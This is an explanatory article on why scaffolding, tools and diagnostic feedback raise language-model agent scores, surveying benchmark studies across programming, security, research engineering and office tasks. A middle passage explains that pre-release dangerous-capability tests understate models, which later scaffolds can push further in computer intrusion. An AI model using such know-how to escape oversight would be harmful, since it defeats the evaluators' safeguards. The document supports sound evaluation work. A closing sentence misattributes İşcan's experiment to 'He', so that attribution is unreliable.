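# Why feedback-rich agentic tasks benefit most from tools and scaffolding

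## What tools, scaffolds and feedback are

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces a continuation of it. By itself it cannot open a file, search the web or run the code it has written. Programmers therefore write software around the model that passes its output to a computer and returns the results, and they can keep improving this software long after the model's release. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) called such improvements "post-training enhancements" and sorted them into five types: tools, prompting, scaffolding, methods of choosing among several candidate answers, and better data for fine-tuning (a short extra round of training). A post-release gain is an increase in what a released model can do that comes from such work. A common view is that these gains are largest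 in programming and computer security, where mistakes produce error messages and a program can check the finished work.

### A programming task from first attempt to revision

Suppose a small shop's website has a page that shows the average value of each customer's orders. Someone reports that the page crashes for customers who have never ordered anything. A programmer gives a language model the bug report and the function that computes the average. The function divides the total value of the orders by the number of orders, which is zero for these customers. The model proposes adding a line that returns 0 if there are no orders.

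This is a sensible answer given only the report and the function, and if the programmer had asked for a single reply, the task would end there. Suppose instead that the software around the model saves the change and runs the project's tests, which are short programs that each call a piece of the code and compare the result with the expected one. All but one pass. The failing test prints its name, a line number and a message that it expected the empty value `None` but got 0. The software adds this printout to the model's input and calls the model again. This time the model outputs a request to open the file that draws the page. That file contains a line that prints "No orders yet" whenever the average is `None`. The model replaces 0 with `None`, every test passes, and the model submits the change.

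The bug report never mentioned `None`. Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026) point out in *Agent Psychometrics* that the tests for such tasks often check properties of the code that the problem statement leaves out. Here, running the tests gave the model a fact it could otherwise only have guessed or found by reading more of the code.

A *tool* is a function outside the model that the model can call. In the shop example, the tools open files, edit them and run tests. Other tools include search engines and calculators. The *scaffold* is the software that runs the model in a loop, carries out its actions and determines what text the model receives next. Many papers call it a "harness", and *MedicalHarness* (Wang, Zhao and Ding, 2026), a comparison of such systems on medical tasks, uses the two words as synonyms. Ge and colleagues count the tools as part of the scaffold, so a reported "effect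 of the scaffold" may include the effect of different tools. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes an agent as a model paired with a scaffold. A *minimal loop* is the simplest scaffold that lets a model act, observe the result and act again, and it is the usual baseline in experiments.

A *verifier* is any procedure that accepts or rejects an answer, such as a test suite, a program that checks mathematical proofs, or a second model that grades the first. The shop's tests verified the change by passing or failing it, and their printout gave *diagnostic feedback*, which is information about what went wrong. A task is *feedback-rich* if its environment quickly returns information about whether and how each action failed. Drafting a legal brief is the opposite, because a court may take months to rule and may never identify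 the paragraph that lost the case.

Researchers measure the effects of tools, scaffolds and feedback on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. SWE-bench Verified, for instance, collects real problem reports from Python projects and uses tests to check solutions. In some experiments, researchers show the model the results of the hidden official tests while it works. Scores with this *oracle feedback* are an upper bound, because nobody has the official tests for a real task in advance.

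### The agent loop in symbols

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, write the loop as three equations. For a single agent, with slightly simplified symbols, they are:

$$a_t = \pi(h_t), \qquad o_t = E(a_t), \qquad h_{t+1} = f(h_t, a_t, o_t)$$

The subscript $t$ counts the steps. The history $h_t$ holds what has happened so far, and $h_0$ contains only the task description. The policy $\pi$, which in this kind of agent is the language model, maps the history to the next action $a_t$. The environment $E$ responds to the action with an observation $o_t$. The update function $f$ appends the action and the observation to the history, and shortens the history when it exceeds the model's maximum input. In the shop example, $h_0$ is the bug report with the function, $a_0$ is the extra line and the command to run the tests, $o_0$ is the printout about `None`,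 and $h_1$ contains all three.

A model that revises its work produces the next attempt from $h_1$, which contains $o_0$, so it uses the feedback. Under *blind resampling*, the scaffold discards the failed attempt and samples again from $h_0$, so the model gets a second chance but doesn't use the feedback.

The equations leave out the fact that actions change the environment. After the first edit, the same test command prints something different. Wang and colleagues therefore add a state $s_t$, which includes the files, the history and the remaining budget, and define a scaffold as three procedures. One builds the model's input from the state, another executes the action and updates the state, and the last determines when to stop. On this definition, the model receives only the part of the state that the scaffold passes on. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without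 Disclosing the Harness*, conclude from a similar formalism that recovery from errors is a property of the scaffold and not of the model. That seems too strong, because a weak model may make the same edit again even after the scaffold delivers the printout about `None`.

Kim and colleagues also give a formal test for whether a task is "agentic". They subtract the success rate of the best possible single reply from that of the best possible interactive policy, then divide the difference by the interactive policy's rate. The task is agentic if the result exceeds some threshold. With invented rates of 15% and 60%, the result is 0.75, so three quarters of the attainable success depends on interaction. As they acknowledge, the definition is relative to current models. It also makes the finding that interaction helps on agentic tasks circular if researchers use it to select those tasks. "Feedback-rich"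 avoids this circularity because it describes the environment, which anyone can inspect before measuring a gain. A task can also be agentic without giving useful feedback. Kim and colleagues count web browsing as agentic, for example, but a search that returns an irrelevant page does not reveal that the model's draft answer is wrong.

### How to express a gain

The *scaffold gain* is a model's score with a given scaffold and tools minus its score on the same tasks in a stated baseline. *Scaffold sensitivity* is the broader notion of how much scores in a domain change, in either direction, when the scaffold and tools change and the model stays fixed. Neither definition specifies a unit, and the choice of unit can reverse a comparison between domains. The figures in this table are invented.

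| Domain | Baseline | With scaffold | Gain in percentage points | Share of headroom closed | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 20% | 40% | 20 | 0.25 | 0.98 |
| Office work | 70% | 85% | 15 | 0.50 | 0.89 |

Programming gains more percentage points than office work, 20 compared with 15. Office work gains more as a share of *headroom*, the distance between the baseline and a perfect score. It closes half of its 30 points of headroom, while programming closes a quarter of its 80. The two gains are nearly equal in log-odds.

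The headroom measure comes from physics teaching. In Hake's example, from *Lessons From the Physics-Education Reform Effort*, a class that rises from 44% to 63% gains 19 of a possible 56 points, or 0.34. *Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound* (2026) uses the measure for language models because a skill with a lower starting score will gain more points for the same effort. But *A comparison of Hake's g and Cohen's d for analyzing gains* (2016) found the measure biased towards groups that start high, which may explain the office workers' lead in the table. The measure also assumes that a perfect score is possible, and faulty tests in a benchmark can make it impossible.

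Log-odds need a little more explanation. The odds of success are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, $p/(1-p)$, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio. A value of zero means an even chance, and a value of one means a chance of 73%, as Ene and Ackerson explain in *Assessing Learning in Small Sized Physics Courses* (2015). Ge and colleagues use this scale to predict whether an agent will solve a particular task:

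$$P(\text{success}) = \sigma(\theta_m + \theta_s - \beta_j)$$

Here $\theta_m$ is the model's ability, $\theta_s$ is the scaffold's ability, $\beta_j$ is the task's difficulty, and $\sigma$ converts log-odds into a probability. If the formula is right, a given scaffold adds the same log-odds to every task, but the gain in percentage points depends on the baseline. One unit of log-odds raises a 50% chance of success to 73%, but 5% only to about 12.5% and 95% to about 98%. A domain can therefore show the largest gain in points simply because its baseline is near the middle, regardless of the feedback its environment provides. *Modeling the link between the plausibility of statements and the truth effect*, a study in the psychology of belief, makes the general point that two influences that simply add on one scale can appear to interact on another.

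On two benchmarks, the formula predicted the results of new pairings of known models and scaffolds almost as well as a version fitted to those results. But all four benchmarks in the study consist of programming or command-line work, so the fit cannot show whether a scaffold adds as much in law or medicine. Another limitation is that the formula applies to single tasks, and the log-odds of an average score are not the average of the tasks' log-odds. The safest practice is to publish both scores, so that readers can calculate the result in all three units, and to be wary of any ranking of domains that holds in only one unit.

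Davidson and colleagues proposed another unit, the compute-equivalent gain. They take the score of a model with an enhancement, estimate how much training computation a model without it would need to reach the same score, and divide that by the computation actually used. A result of 5 means that the enhancement raised the benchmark score as much as five times the training computation would. Most of the techniques they surveyed had gains above 5. The unit allows comparisons between benchmarks with different scoring, but a large gain on one benchmark does not mean that the enhancement helps with other tasks. A calculator, for example, may produce a large gain in arithmetic and none in essay writing.

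### Baselines and computing budgets

The measured gain from a scaffold depends on the baseline. Zhang and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified under three scaffolds, with at most 50 steps per task. The model solved 55.0% with a minimal scaffold, 58.5% with one that compressed the history and retried failed tool calls, and 63.5% with one that added self-checks and a way to return to earlier states. The last scaffold therefore gained 8.5 points over the minimal one but 5.0 over the middle one. Neither figure measures how much a loop improves on a single reply, because even the minimal scaffold allowed up to 50 steps.

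Training also complicates the choice of baseline. In *DCAS* (2026), a study of command-line coding agents, every fine-tuned model did worse on at least one scaffold other than the one used in its training. If the unfamiliar scaffold is the baseline, part of the apparent gain only recovers that loss.

The computing budget matters because more attempts alone can raise a score. *Coverage* is the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts is correct, whether or not anyone can tell which. If a model solves a task on one attempt in five, and the attempts are independent, five attempts give a coverage of $1 - 0.8^5$, or 67%. A scaffold that makes five attempts and uses a verifier to pick out a correct one would reach that figure without any diagnostic feedback. Davidson and colleagues estimated that LATS, an early agent that searches through alternative solutions, used about 80 times as much computation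 as plain prompting on a programming benchmark. Careful comparisons therefore fix the budget. Kim and colleagues matched the total number of iterations, and Wang and colleagues held the tasks, the model, the length of its input and the time limit constant while changing the scaffold.

A fixed budget can understate what a model can do. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, uses a simple scaffold in its cybersecurity tests and a cap of 2.5 million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, both choices lead it to underestimate the models, which it accepts so that it can compare them.

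Such understatement is the main safety reason to study scaffold gains. Developers test a model for dangerous abilities before release, but others may later add better tools and scaffolds at little cost. Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models, calls a related problem the "evals gap". *Frontier Lag* (2026) summarises it as models failing without tools or scaffolding but often succeeding under better conditions. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer whose policy is to test models with the tools and scaffolding that an attacker might currently use, though this cannot cover scaffolds that nobody has built yet. Davidson and colleagues suggested a "safety buffer", which means starting protective measures before a model reaches the level of ability considered dangerous. How wide the buffer should be depends on how much the model will gain later. If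 computer intrusion gains far more than, say, planning a laboratory experiment, a single buffer for both will be too narrow for intrusion or needlessly wide for planning.

### Proposed explanations

Four mechanisms could make tools and scaffolding help more in some domains than in others. Error signals give the model information about a failed attempt that it can use in the next one. Automatic checking lets the scaffold keep correct answers and reject wrong ones, so extra attempts produce more successes. Subgoals divide a long task into parts that the model can complete and check separately. Tools can supply knowledge or calculations that the model would otherwise have to produce itself.

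Programming usually offers all of these together, so a high score on a programming benchmark can't be traced to any one of them. In the shop example, the printout contained an error signal, the tests also checked the answer, and the file viewer supplied a fact about the page. The score would have been the same if the model had got the repair right on a second blind attempt. Two other factors affect all four mechanisms. On long tasks, the scaffold has to keep a record of earlier steps that no longer fit into the model's input, and the model's ability affects both how much help it needs and how well it can use that help.

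## Measured gains by domain

An ideal test of the claim would give the same models comparable scaffolds and equal computing budgets across many domains. Existing studies meet only some of these conditions, and many cover a single domain.

### Estimates from 2023

Davidson and colleagues based their 2023 survey on published results, not new experiments. They looked for cases in which a smaller model with an enhancement beat a larger model without it. One example is Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), trained to call a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It beat GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, on tests of facts, arithmetic and dates. GPT-3 took an estimated 20 times as much computation to train, so Toolformer's compute-equivalent gain is above 20.

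Programming did not stand out in the survey. The LATS agent had a gain above 10 on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, and the methods AlphaCode used to choose among its candidate programs had a gain of about 6. On a maths benchmark, a verifier that rated 100 candidate answers had a gain above 26. The largest gain, above 3,900, came from training a model on human examples and preferences so that it follows instructions. The second largest, above 2,000, came from combining cleaner training data with majority voting on two maths benchmarks. Both involve fine-tuning, so they provide little evidence about scaffolds.

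These figures can't be used to rank domains, because most of them are lower bounds. A technique listed at "more than 10" may have had a larger effect than one listed at "more than 26". Davidson and colleagues also had little confidence in any individual estimate. The survey also came early, when models had few successes on long agentic tasks for scaffolding to build on. In UK AISI's tests in late 2023, the best models completed fewer than 5% of the software tasks that take a person an hour or more.

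### Software engineering

UK AISI later compared the strongest models over time with the strongest agents on SWE-bench, the benchmark family that includes SWE-bench Verified. The models ran in a minimal loop, while each agent combined a top model with the best scaffold any outside developer had built. The gap was widest in late 2024, when scaffolding gave "an almost 40% increase in average success rate".

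The 40% gain that UK AISI reports could mean 40 percentage points or a relative increase of 40%. From a baseline of 40%, the first would lead to 80% and the second to 56%. UK AISI does not specify which it means, and its chart has no numbers on the data points. A relative increase is more likely, since the same publication uses "percentage points" for a gain in computer security.

The comparison also does not strictly measure the gain from scaffolding. The two trends may include different models at the same date. The better trend takes the best result from many competing scaffolds, while the other uses a single plain design, and the description does not indicate that both had the same computing budget. These differences could all widen the gap. In AISI's latest tests, which covered models up to October 2025, the two trends showed signs of converging, though the institute could not tell whether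 scaffolds had become less useful or the benchmark had become too easy.

*Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, from the research organisation Center for AI Safety (CAIS), offers a cleaner comparison. It tests three sizes of GPT-5.4 on a harder successor to SWE-bench, using two scaffolds: Terminus-2, which offers only a command line, and Codex, OpenAI's own coding agent. Switching from Terminus-2 to Codex raised the full model's score from 50.5% to 54.7% (4.2 points), the mini version's from 38.3% to 50.7% (12.4 points), and the nano version's from 37.4% to 52.1% (14.7 points).

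The largest gain is more than three times the smallest, even though the tasks and the two scaffolds were the same throughout. A single figure for the gain in software engineering therefore means little without the model's name. Some of the difference may also come from the models' familiarity with Codex, since OpenAI develops both.

### Computer security

UK AISI also tested how far a better scaffold could raise a leading model's score on its computer security tasks. Its staff spent two weeks refining the model's instructions, command-line tool and agent structure. With a cap of 2.5 million tokens per attempt, the model scored nearly 10 percentage points higher than with their previous best scaffold. The new scaffold also reached a 25% success rate with about 13% of the tokens that an unoptimised scaffold needed.

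Since the baseline was already the institute's best scaffold, the gain over a minimal loop was probably larger than 10 points. However, the choice of tasks may have inflated the measured gain. The main text reports the gain on the "development set", while the chart's caption describes tuning on a separate development set. If the staff measured the gain on the tasks they had used for tuning, part of it may not carry over to new tasks.

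The token cap matters at least as much as the scaffold's design. A scaffold's stopping rule sets this cap, so raising it is a crude change to the scaffold. In a later study, *More compute, more capability*, AISI gave agents far more tokens and found that about 8% of its security tasks were solved only with budgets of 10 million or more. It measured the effect as a *time horizon*, here the length of task, in expert working time, that a model completes 80% of the time. Raising the cap from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the horizon from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours for one recent model, and from about 2 hours to 14 at the frontier. The 14-hour figure looks like an extrapolation, because AISI says the longest task in this suite is 12 hours.

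AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a study with the testing company Irregular, supports the same conclusion. But there is now less room to measure further gains, because the newest models AISI tested succeed nearly every time on the suite's longest tasks, even with a simple scaffold and the 2.5-million-token cap.

### Research engineering

*AUTOLAB* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives an agent a program that works but performs poorly, and 2 to 12 hours to improve it. The tasks include speeding up a sorting routine and training a small language model. They are feedback-rich by design, because the agent can run a local test after every change and see the result.

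For tasks about speed, the score depends on the ratio between running times:

$$s = \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{\log(m_B/m)}{\log(m_B/m_R)}$$

Here $m_B$ is the running time of the original program, $m_R$ that of a human-written reference solution, and $m$ that of the agent's version. The benchmark clips scores to the range 0 to 1. An agent that leaves the program unchanged scores 0, and one that matches the reference scores 0.5. In one task the original takes 750 milliseconds and the reference takes 100. The best agent reached 18 milliseconds, a score of about 0.93.

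Xu, Huang and colleagues then reran four models on 25 of the tasks in three different scaffolds. Kimi K2.6 averaged 0.21 in a lightweight scaffold called pi-mono and 0.64 in a modified version of mini-swe-agent. On the 750-millisecond task, those scores would correspond to running times of about 320 and 57 milliseconds. GPT-5.4, by contrast, scored 0.50 in pi-mono, far ahead of the other three models, and did slightly worse in mini-swe-agent than in the benchmark's default scaffold.

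The difference of 0.43 for Kimi K2.6 is hard to attribute to any one cause. Xu, Huang and colleagues had rewritten the instructions in mini-swe-agent to tell the model to keep optimising and not to submit early. An attempt cost $2.05 in mini-swe-agent and $0.40 in pi-mono, so the better scaffold also used about five times as much paid computation. Feedback probably made the extra work worthwhile, since each new measurement showed whether a change had helped. But the experiment has no tasks without such measurements for comparison.

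### Studies that cover several domains

In *Just a Wrapper?*, Gundlach, Brown and colleagues analysed data from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which runs 18 models on eight benchmarks, usually in both a general scaffold and one designed for the benchmark. After they controlled for cost and benchmark difficulty, the choice of scaffold explained more of the variation in scores than the choice of model did.

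Two results fit the claim about feedback. On ScienceAgentBench, where agents write programs to analyse scientific data, a scaffold that has models debug their own programs made them consistently more accurate and cheaper to run. On GAIA, a set of questions that require web searches and other tools, a specialised research scaffold helped some models and harmed others. A third result fits less well, because the software-repair scaffold SWE-agent lowered some models' scores. The dataset is also limited as evidence about domains, because most of the specialised scaffolds appear on only one benchmark. A large gain there may reflect a good design, a domain that benefits from scaffolding, or a poor fit between the general scaffold and the task.

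AISI's budget study compares domains more uniformly because it made the same kind of change in each. Raising the cap from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved results by about 25% on two software benchmarks. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult academic questions, raising the cap to only 5 million improved results by about 22%. On health questions, the models stopped improving within their usual budgets. AISI concludes that computation helps most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running code.

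The health result supports this conclusion, but the academic questions complicate it. Scores on them rose nearly as much as in programming with a smaller increase in budget, even though questions in subjects like history or chemistry provide no error message when a draft answer is wrong. The institute again does not say whether its percentages are points or relative changes. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports similarly mixed results from seven benchmarks in software, maths, medicine and security. Allowing repeated submissions helped broadly, while the value of larger budgets and outside feedback varied by benchmark.

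#### HarnessFlow

*HARNESSFLOW* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides the best-controlled comparison across domains. For each benchmark, an AI coding agent started with the agent supplied by the benchmark's creators and rewrote its scaffold up to 15 times. The coding agent could see scores and records from one set of tasks, and the final results come from a separate set. The model was always GPT-5.4-mini, with the same tools and limits per task. Each score is the average of five runs.

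The table adds two columns calculated from Hong and colleagues' results: the share of headroom that the new scaffold closed, and its gain over Codex, which they ran on the same tasks with the same model.

| Benchmark and task | Initial score | New score | Gain in points | Share of headroom closed | Gain over Codex |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop: buying a described product in a simulated shop | 47.8 | 69.5 | 21.7 | 0.42 | 3.3 |
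| TAU2-bench: serving a simulated customer | 64.0 | 81.8 | 17.9 | 0.50 | 5.9 |
| AppWorld: running errands in simulated apps | 72.0 | 80.8 | 8.8 | 0.31 | 7.5 |
| SWE-bench Verified: repairing software | 67.1 | 75.4 | 8.3 | 0.25 | 6.7 |
| BrowseComp-Plus: answering research questions | 72.4 | 76.9 | 4.5 | 0.16 | 2.2 |
| BigCodeBench-Hard: writing short programs | 28.3 | 32.5 | 4.2 | 0.06 | 2.3 |

The two programming benchmarks rank fourth and sixth whether one measures gains in points, headroom or log-odds, so the choice of unit does not explain their ranking. Shopping gained more than twice as many points as software repair.

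However, the baseline explains a good deal of the difference in gains. Replacing the original agent with Codex, a coding agent, raised the shopping score on WebShop by 18.4 points but the score on SWE-bench Verified by only 1.6. The original shopping agent was evidently weak, while the one for software repair was already close to a professional product. With Codex as the baseline, the errands in AppWorld gain the most by a small margin, software repair moves up to second place, and shopping drops to fourth.

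This table also shows why "programming" is a poor proxy for "feedback-rich". In TAU2-bench, a customer replies to each message and the shop's or airline's software returns the result of each request, so an agent can often discover a mistake before the task ends. BigCodeBench-Hard requires a short program, and its official tests stay hidden until the program is complete. If tasks were classified by amount of feedback rather than by subject, the gains in customer service and the small gain on short programs would count less clearly against the claim. WebShop would still be awkward, because its pages show what the agent has selected but not whether it is the right product.

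#### Harness²

*HARNESS²* (Xu, Chen et al., 2026) tested another automatic method for improving scaffolds. The system writes a new scaffold for each task without access to correct answers. It first runs the task in the existing scaffold. An editing model, usually Claude Opus 4.8, then proposes two revised scaffolds, runs the task in each, compares the runs and combines the changes that seem to have helped. A final run in the combined scaffold produces the answer, so one round takes four runs of the task instead of one.

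The study's headline result contradicts the claim. With Gemini 3.5 Flash in a scaffold called OpenCode, the method added 7.4 points on code, 8.4 on web tasks and 9.4 on office work. That was a larger version of the procedure with 20 runs per task, after which a model chose the answer to submit. It was also only one of four combinations of model and starting scaffold:

| Model and starting scaffold | Baseline: code / web / office | Gain with 4 runs | Gain with 20 runs |
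|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, OpenCode | 73.4 / 69.9 / 74.0 | 3.1 / 6.5 / 5.5 | 7.4 / 8.4 / 9.4 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, Codex | 74.0 / 72.5 / 77.0 | 5.4 / 2.2 / 1.5 | 7.0 / 4.8 / 5.8 |
| GLM-5, OpenCode | 58.4 / 59.2 / 75.1 | 18.7 / 9.9 / 5.7 | 23.5 / 15.2 / 7.4 |
| GLM-5, Codex | 56.8 / 59.6 / 76.9 | 18.1 / 10.4 / 4.2 | 20.4 / 13.7 / 7.4 |

Code gained most in the other three combinations, with both the small and the large number of runs. The order in the first combination is uncertain because code and office work differ by only two points, and the baseline scores varied between repetitions with standard deviations of 2.2 to 4.2 points.

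GLM-5 provides the more informative comparison because its baselines for code and web tasks were almost equal, so neither domain had much more room to improve than the other. The same study includes a legal benchmark on which GLM-5 began at 59.6% in OpenCode and 58.1% in Codex. With four runs per task, legal work gained 11.8 and 7.8 points, compared with about 18 for code. Code therefore gained much more than web or legal work, although the three baselines were within about three points of each other. However, the legal score is the share of grading criteria that an answer meets, so a point there may not represent the same amount of improvement.

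The choice of scaffold could raise or lower GLM-5's score more on code than on web tasks or office work. Xu, Chen and colleagues compared their method with three others. In Codex, GLM-5's code score ranged from 49.5 to 76.8 depending on the method, and two of the other methods left it below the baseline. The range was about 10 points for web tasks and 5 for office work. For Gemini 3.5 Flash in OpenCode, however, code had the narrowest range of the three domains.

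These results don't isolate the effect of feedback. The new scaffolds had more runs than the baseline, and a stronger model designed them, so GLM-5 may have benefited from knowledge that Claude Opus 4.8 wrote into its instructions. When Xu, Chen and colleagues let models edit their own scaffolds, all five models still improved on every benchmark, which suggests that a stronger editor isn't essential. More runs alone don't explain the gains, since two rival methods gained less or fluctuated as they received more runs.

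### Which results can be compared

The next table lists the main results. Gains are in percentage or benchmark points unless the table gives another unit. Semicolons separate results in the order of the domains or models listed.

| Domain | Source | Model | Baseline | Gain | Budget control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software repair | UK AISI | Strongest of the day | Minimal loop | Almost 40%, probably relative | None stated |
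| Software repair | CAIS | GPT-5.4; mini; nano | Command-line scaffold | 4.2; 12.4; 14.7 | None stated |
| Computer security | UK AISI | One leading model | Previous best scaffold | Nearly 10 | 2.5 million tokens per attempt |
| Research engineering | Xu, Huang and colleagues | Kimi K2.6 | Lightweight scaffold | 0.43 on a scale from 0 to 1 | Time limit only; cost rose fivefold |
| Shopping; customer service; software repair; short programs | Hong and colleagues | GPT-5.4-mini | Benchmark's own agent | 21.7; 17.9; 8.3; 4.2 | Same limits per task |
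| Code; web; office; legal | Xu, Chen and colleagues | GLM-5 | Unmodified OpenCode | 18.7; 9.9; 5.7; 11.8 | None; four runs against one |
| Code; web; office; legal | Xu, Chen and colleagues | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Unmodified OpenCode | 3.1; 6.5; 5.5; 2.0 | None; four runs against one |

Only the gains within each of the last three rows can be compared across domains, and even there the quality of the starting scaffold and the scoring method vary. The first four rows cannot be ranked against one another or against the rest. For example, the security gain of nearly 10 points is measured from a strong scaffold with a fixed budget, while the code gain of 18.7 points is measured from a standard scaffold that had a quarter as many runs.

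There is good evidence that scaffolds can produce large gains in programming, security and research engineering, but much weaker evidence that these domains gain the most. Code gained the most in three of the four combinations in *HARNESS²*, two of which used the same weaker model, but it gained less than shopping, customer service and simulated errands in *HARNESSFLOW*. These results suggest that code often gains most when the model is weak and the starting scaffold leaves much to improve, and that other interactive tasks can gain as much or more under similar conditions.

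These scaffold comparisons also cover a narrow range of domains. None includes persuasion, which would make a useful contrast because a conversation rarely reveals whether the other person has changed their mind. Of the domains covered, legal and office work provide the least feedback, but even there an agent can reopen a file and compare its figures with the source documents. In one office task from Xu, Chen and colleagues, a scaffold that required these checks helped raise the score from 43.1 to 77.8. The subject of a task therefore predicts the gain poorly unless we also know what the agent can observe and check while it works.

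## Error messages from running the output

Most programming agents run the code they write and use the result to revise it. *Is Three the Magic Number?* (Kiecker, Reichmann and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual loop. The model writes a program from the task description, and the scaffold compiles it or runs tests on it. If something fails, the scaffold adds the failed program and the error message to the model's input, asks for a correction, and checks the new version the same way. The loop ends when a version passes or the number of repairs reaches a limit. The shop's website needed one repair, after the printout about `None`.

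Kiecker and colleagues ran this loop in four existing tools and in a plain chat-style setup, with three inexpensive models and up to ten repairs per task. Completion rates rose steeply over the first three or four repairs and had nearly leveled off by the seventh. These curves could look much the same even if the error messages were useless, because every repair is also another attempt, and extra attempts raise the chance of success even without feedback.

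Researchers raised this problem soon after such loops became popular. In 2023, Shinn and colleagues introduced Reflexion, in which the model writes down what went wrong before it tries again, and reported gains over systems that do not iterate. As Verma recounts in *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (2026), Olausson and colleagues examined how much compute such loops use a year later and found that repair was often no better than drawing more independent samples.

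### Separating the error from the extra attempt

A repair gives the model three things that a single attempt doesn't: another try, the failed program, and a description of the failure. Verma measured the effect of each separately by giving the same models the same number of retries with different inputs.

The tasks were the 378 short Python exercises in MBPP+, a benchmark that checks each answer with many tests. The smallest model was Qwen2.5-Coder with 1.5 billion parameters. It solved 56.6% of the exercises on its first attempt. Verma then allowed up to eight retries on each failed exercise, under several conditions that all started from the same first attempts:

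- With blind resampling, the model received only the original task again. Its score rose to 74.9%.
- With a failure notice, it also received its failed program and a statement that the program was wrong, with no further detail. Its score rose to 68.8%.
- With real test output, it received the failed program, the input that caused the failure, the expected value and the value the program produced. Its score again rose to 68.8%.

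If $S_1$ is the score on the first attempt, and $S_B$, $S_N$ and $S_T$ are the scores with blind resampling, the notice and the test output, the total gain from repair splits into three parts:

$$S_T - S_1 = (S_B - S_1) + (S_N - S_B) + (S_T - S_N)$$

The first bracket is the value of another attempt, the second is the effect of seeing the failed program, and the third is the value of the diagnostic content. For the 1.5B model, the sum is 18.3 − 6.1 + 0.0 = 12.2 points. A developer who compared the loop with a single attempt would credit error messages with this gain, even though the loop scores 6.1 points lower than blind resampling.

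The next table shows the split for all three model sizes. All figures except the first column of scores are differences in percentage points, and sums may be off by 0.1 because of rounding.

| Model | First attempt | Another attempt | Seeing the failed program | Diagnostic content | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 56.6% | +18.3 | −6.1 | 0.0 | +12.2 |
| 3B | 59.8% | +18.0 | −6.9 | +2.6 | +13.7 |
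| 7B | 70.9% | +11.1 | −1.9 | +0.8 | +10.1 |

None of the gains from diagnostic content is statistically significant, nor is the 7B model's loss from seeing its failed program, but the two larger losses are. Every model also produced the fewest tokens with blind resampling. The 1.5B model produced 63,000 tokens with it and 129,000 with the test output.

If anything, the design should have favoured showing the model the test output, because the failing inputs came from the same tests that determined the score. With this oracle feedback, a model could have used the expected values to write a program that passed. But blind resampling also needs the tests, because the scaffold uses them to decide when to stop. The large gain from another attempt therefore depends on automatic checking, which the next section covers, but not on showing the model an error.

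### Anchoring

Verma attributes the loss to *anchoring*. A model that sees its failed program tends to make small changes to it, while a model that starts again is free to choose a different method. Verma compared the text of consecutive attempts and found that models reproduced a nearly identical program in 33% to 68% of retries when they could see the previous one, and in 2% to 14% with blind resampling.

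A longer input could also confuse a small model regardless of content. To test this, Verma added two solved exercises to the input before the first attempt, and the scores did not change detectably. The extra text was similar in length to a failed program, so length alone is unlikely to explain the loss. The loss also persisted when Verma ran the 1.5B model without the numerical compression used in the main experiment, and when he switched to DeepSeek-Coder, a model family from another company.

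Anchoring does less damage when the first attempt is better. Small changes can fix a program that uses the right method but has one wrong comparison, whereas they waste the remaining attempts if the whole method is wrong. Verma found that larger models stayed about as close to their previous programs as smaller ones did, but lost less by doing so. Across six combinations of model and compression, the loss shrank almost linearly as the first-attempt score rose, with a correlation of 0.96.

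Part of that pattern is arithmetic, because a model that solves more exercises on its first attempt has fewer remaining exercises that can contribute to the loss. The last column below corrects for this by dividing the loss by the share of exercises the model failed on its first attempt.

| Model | First attempt | Loss from seeing the failed program | Loss as a share of failed exercises |
|---|---|---|---|
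| DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B | 20.1% | 13.8 points | 17% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, uncompressed | 56.1% | 7.9 points | 18% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B | 56.6% | 6.1 points | 14% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 3B | 59.8% | 6.9 points | 17% |
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 60.8% | 4.5 points | 11% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 70.9% | 1.9 points | 6% |

After the correction, the four weakest entries lose about the same amount, and only the two largest models lose less. The loss from anchoring probably shrinks as ability increases, but two models are weak evidence of how quickly.

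Verma also tried a version close to Reflexion, in which the model received the test output and explained the failure before rewriting the program. This reduced the anchoring slightly. The 7B model reached 82.8%, compared with 82.0% for blind resampling, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. The method also used 2.5 times as many tokens as blind resampling.

### Harder tasks and facts from failed tests

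*Falsification, Not Exposure* (İşcan, 2026) reports a similar experiment in which the content of the error did matter. The experiment used three models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters on MBPP+ and on HumanEval+, another set of short Python exercises. It included only the 290 pairs of a model and an exercise for which eight earlier attempts had all failed. Each condition then allowed four new attempts, and a program had to pass both the public tests and a set that never appeared in the model's input.

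| What the model received besides the task | Pairs solved, out of 290 |
|---|---|
| Nothing (blind resampling) | 26 |
| Its failed program and up to six failed tests | 26 |
| Up to six failed tests only | 15 |
| Its failed program and generic advice in the same layout | 11 |
| Its failed program only | 8 |

The most careful comparison is between failed tests and generic advice. Both prompts contained a failed program, the same instruction to correct it and the same number of bullet points, so only the content of the bullets differed. The model solved 15 more pairs when the bullets listed real test failures. İşcan concluded that the useful signal comes from facts from running the program, not from seeing the failed program again.

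The results from He and Verma agree more than their conclusions suggest. In both experiments, a small model did worse when shown its failed program than with blind resampling, and adding the test results gave no clear advantage over blind resampling. The experiments differ on whether real test results are better than an empty notice once the failed program is in the input.

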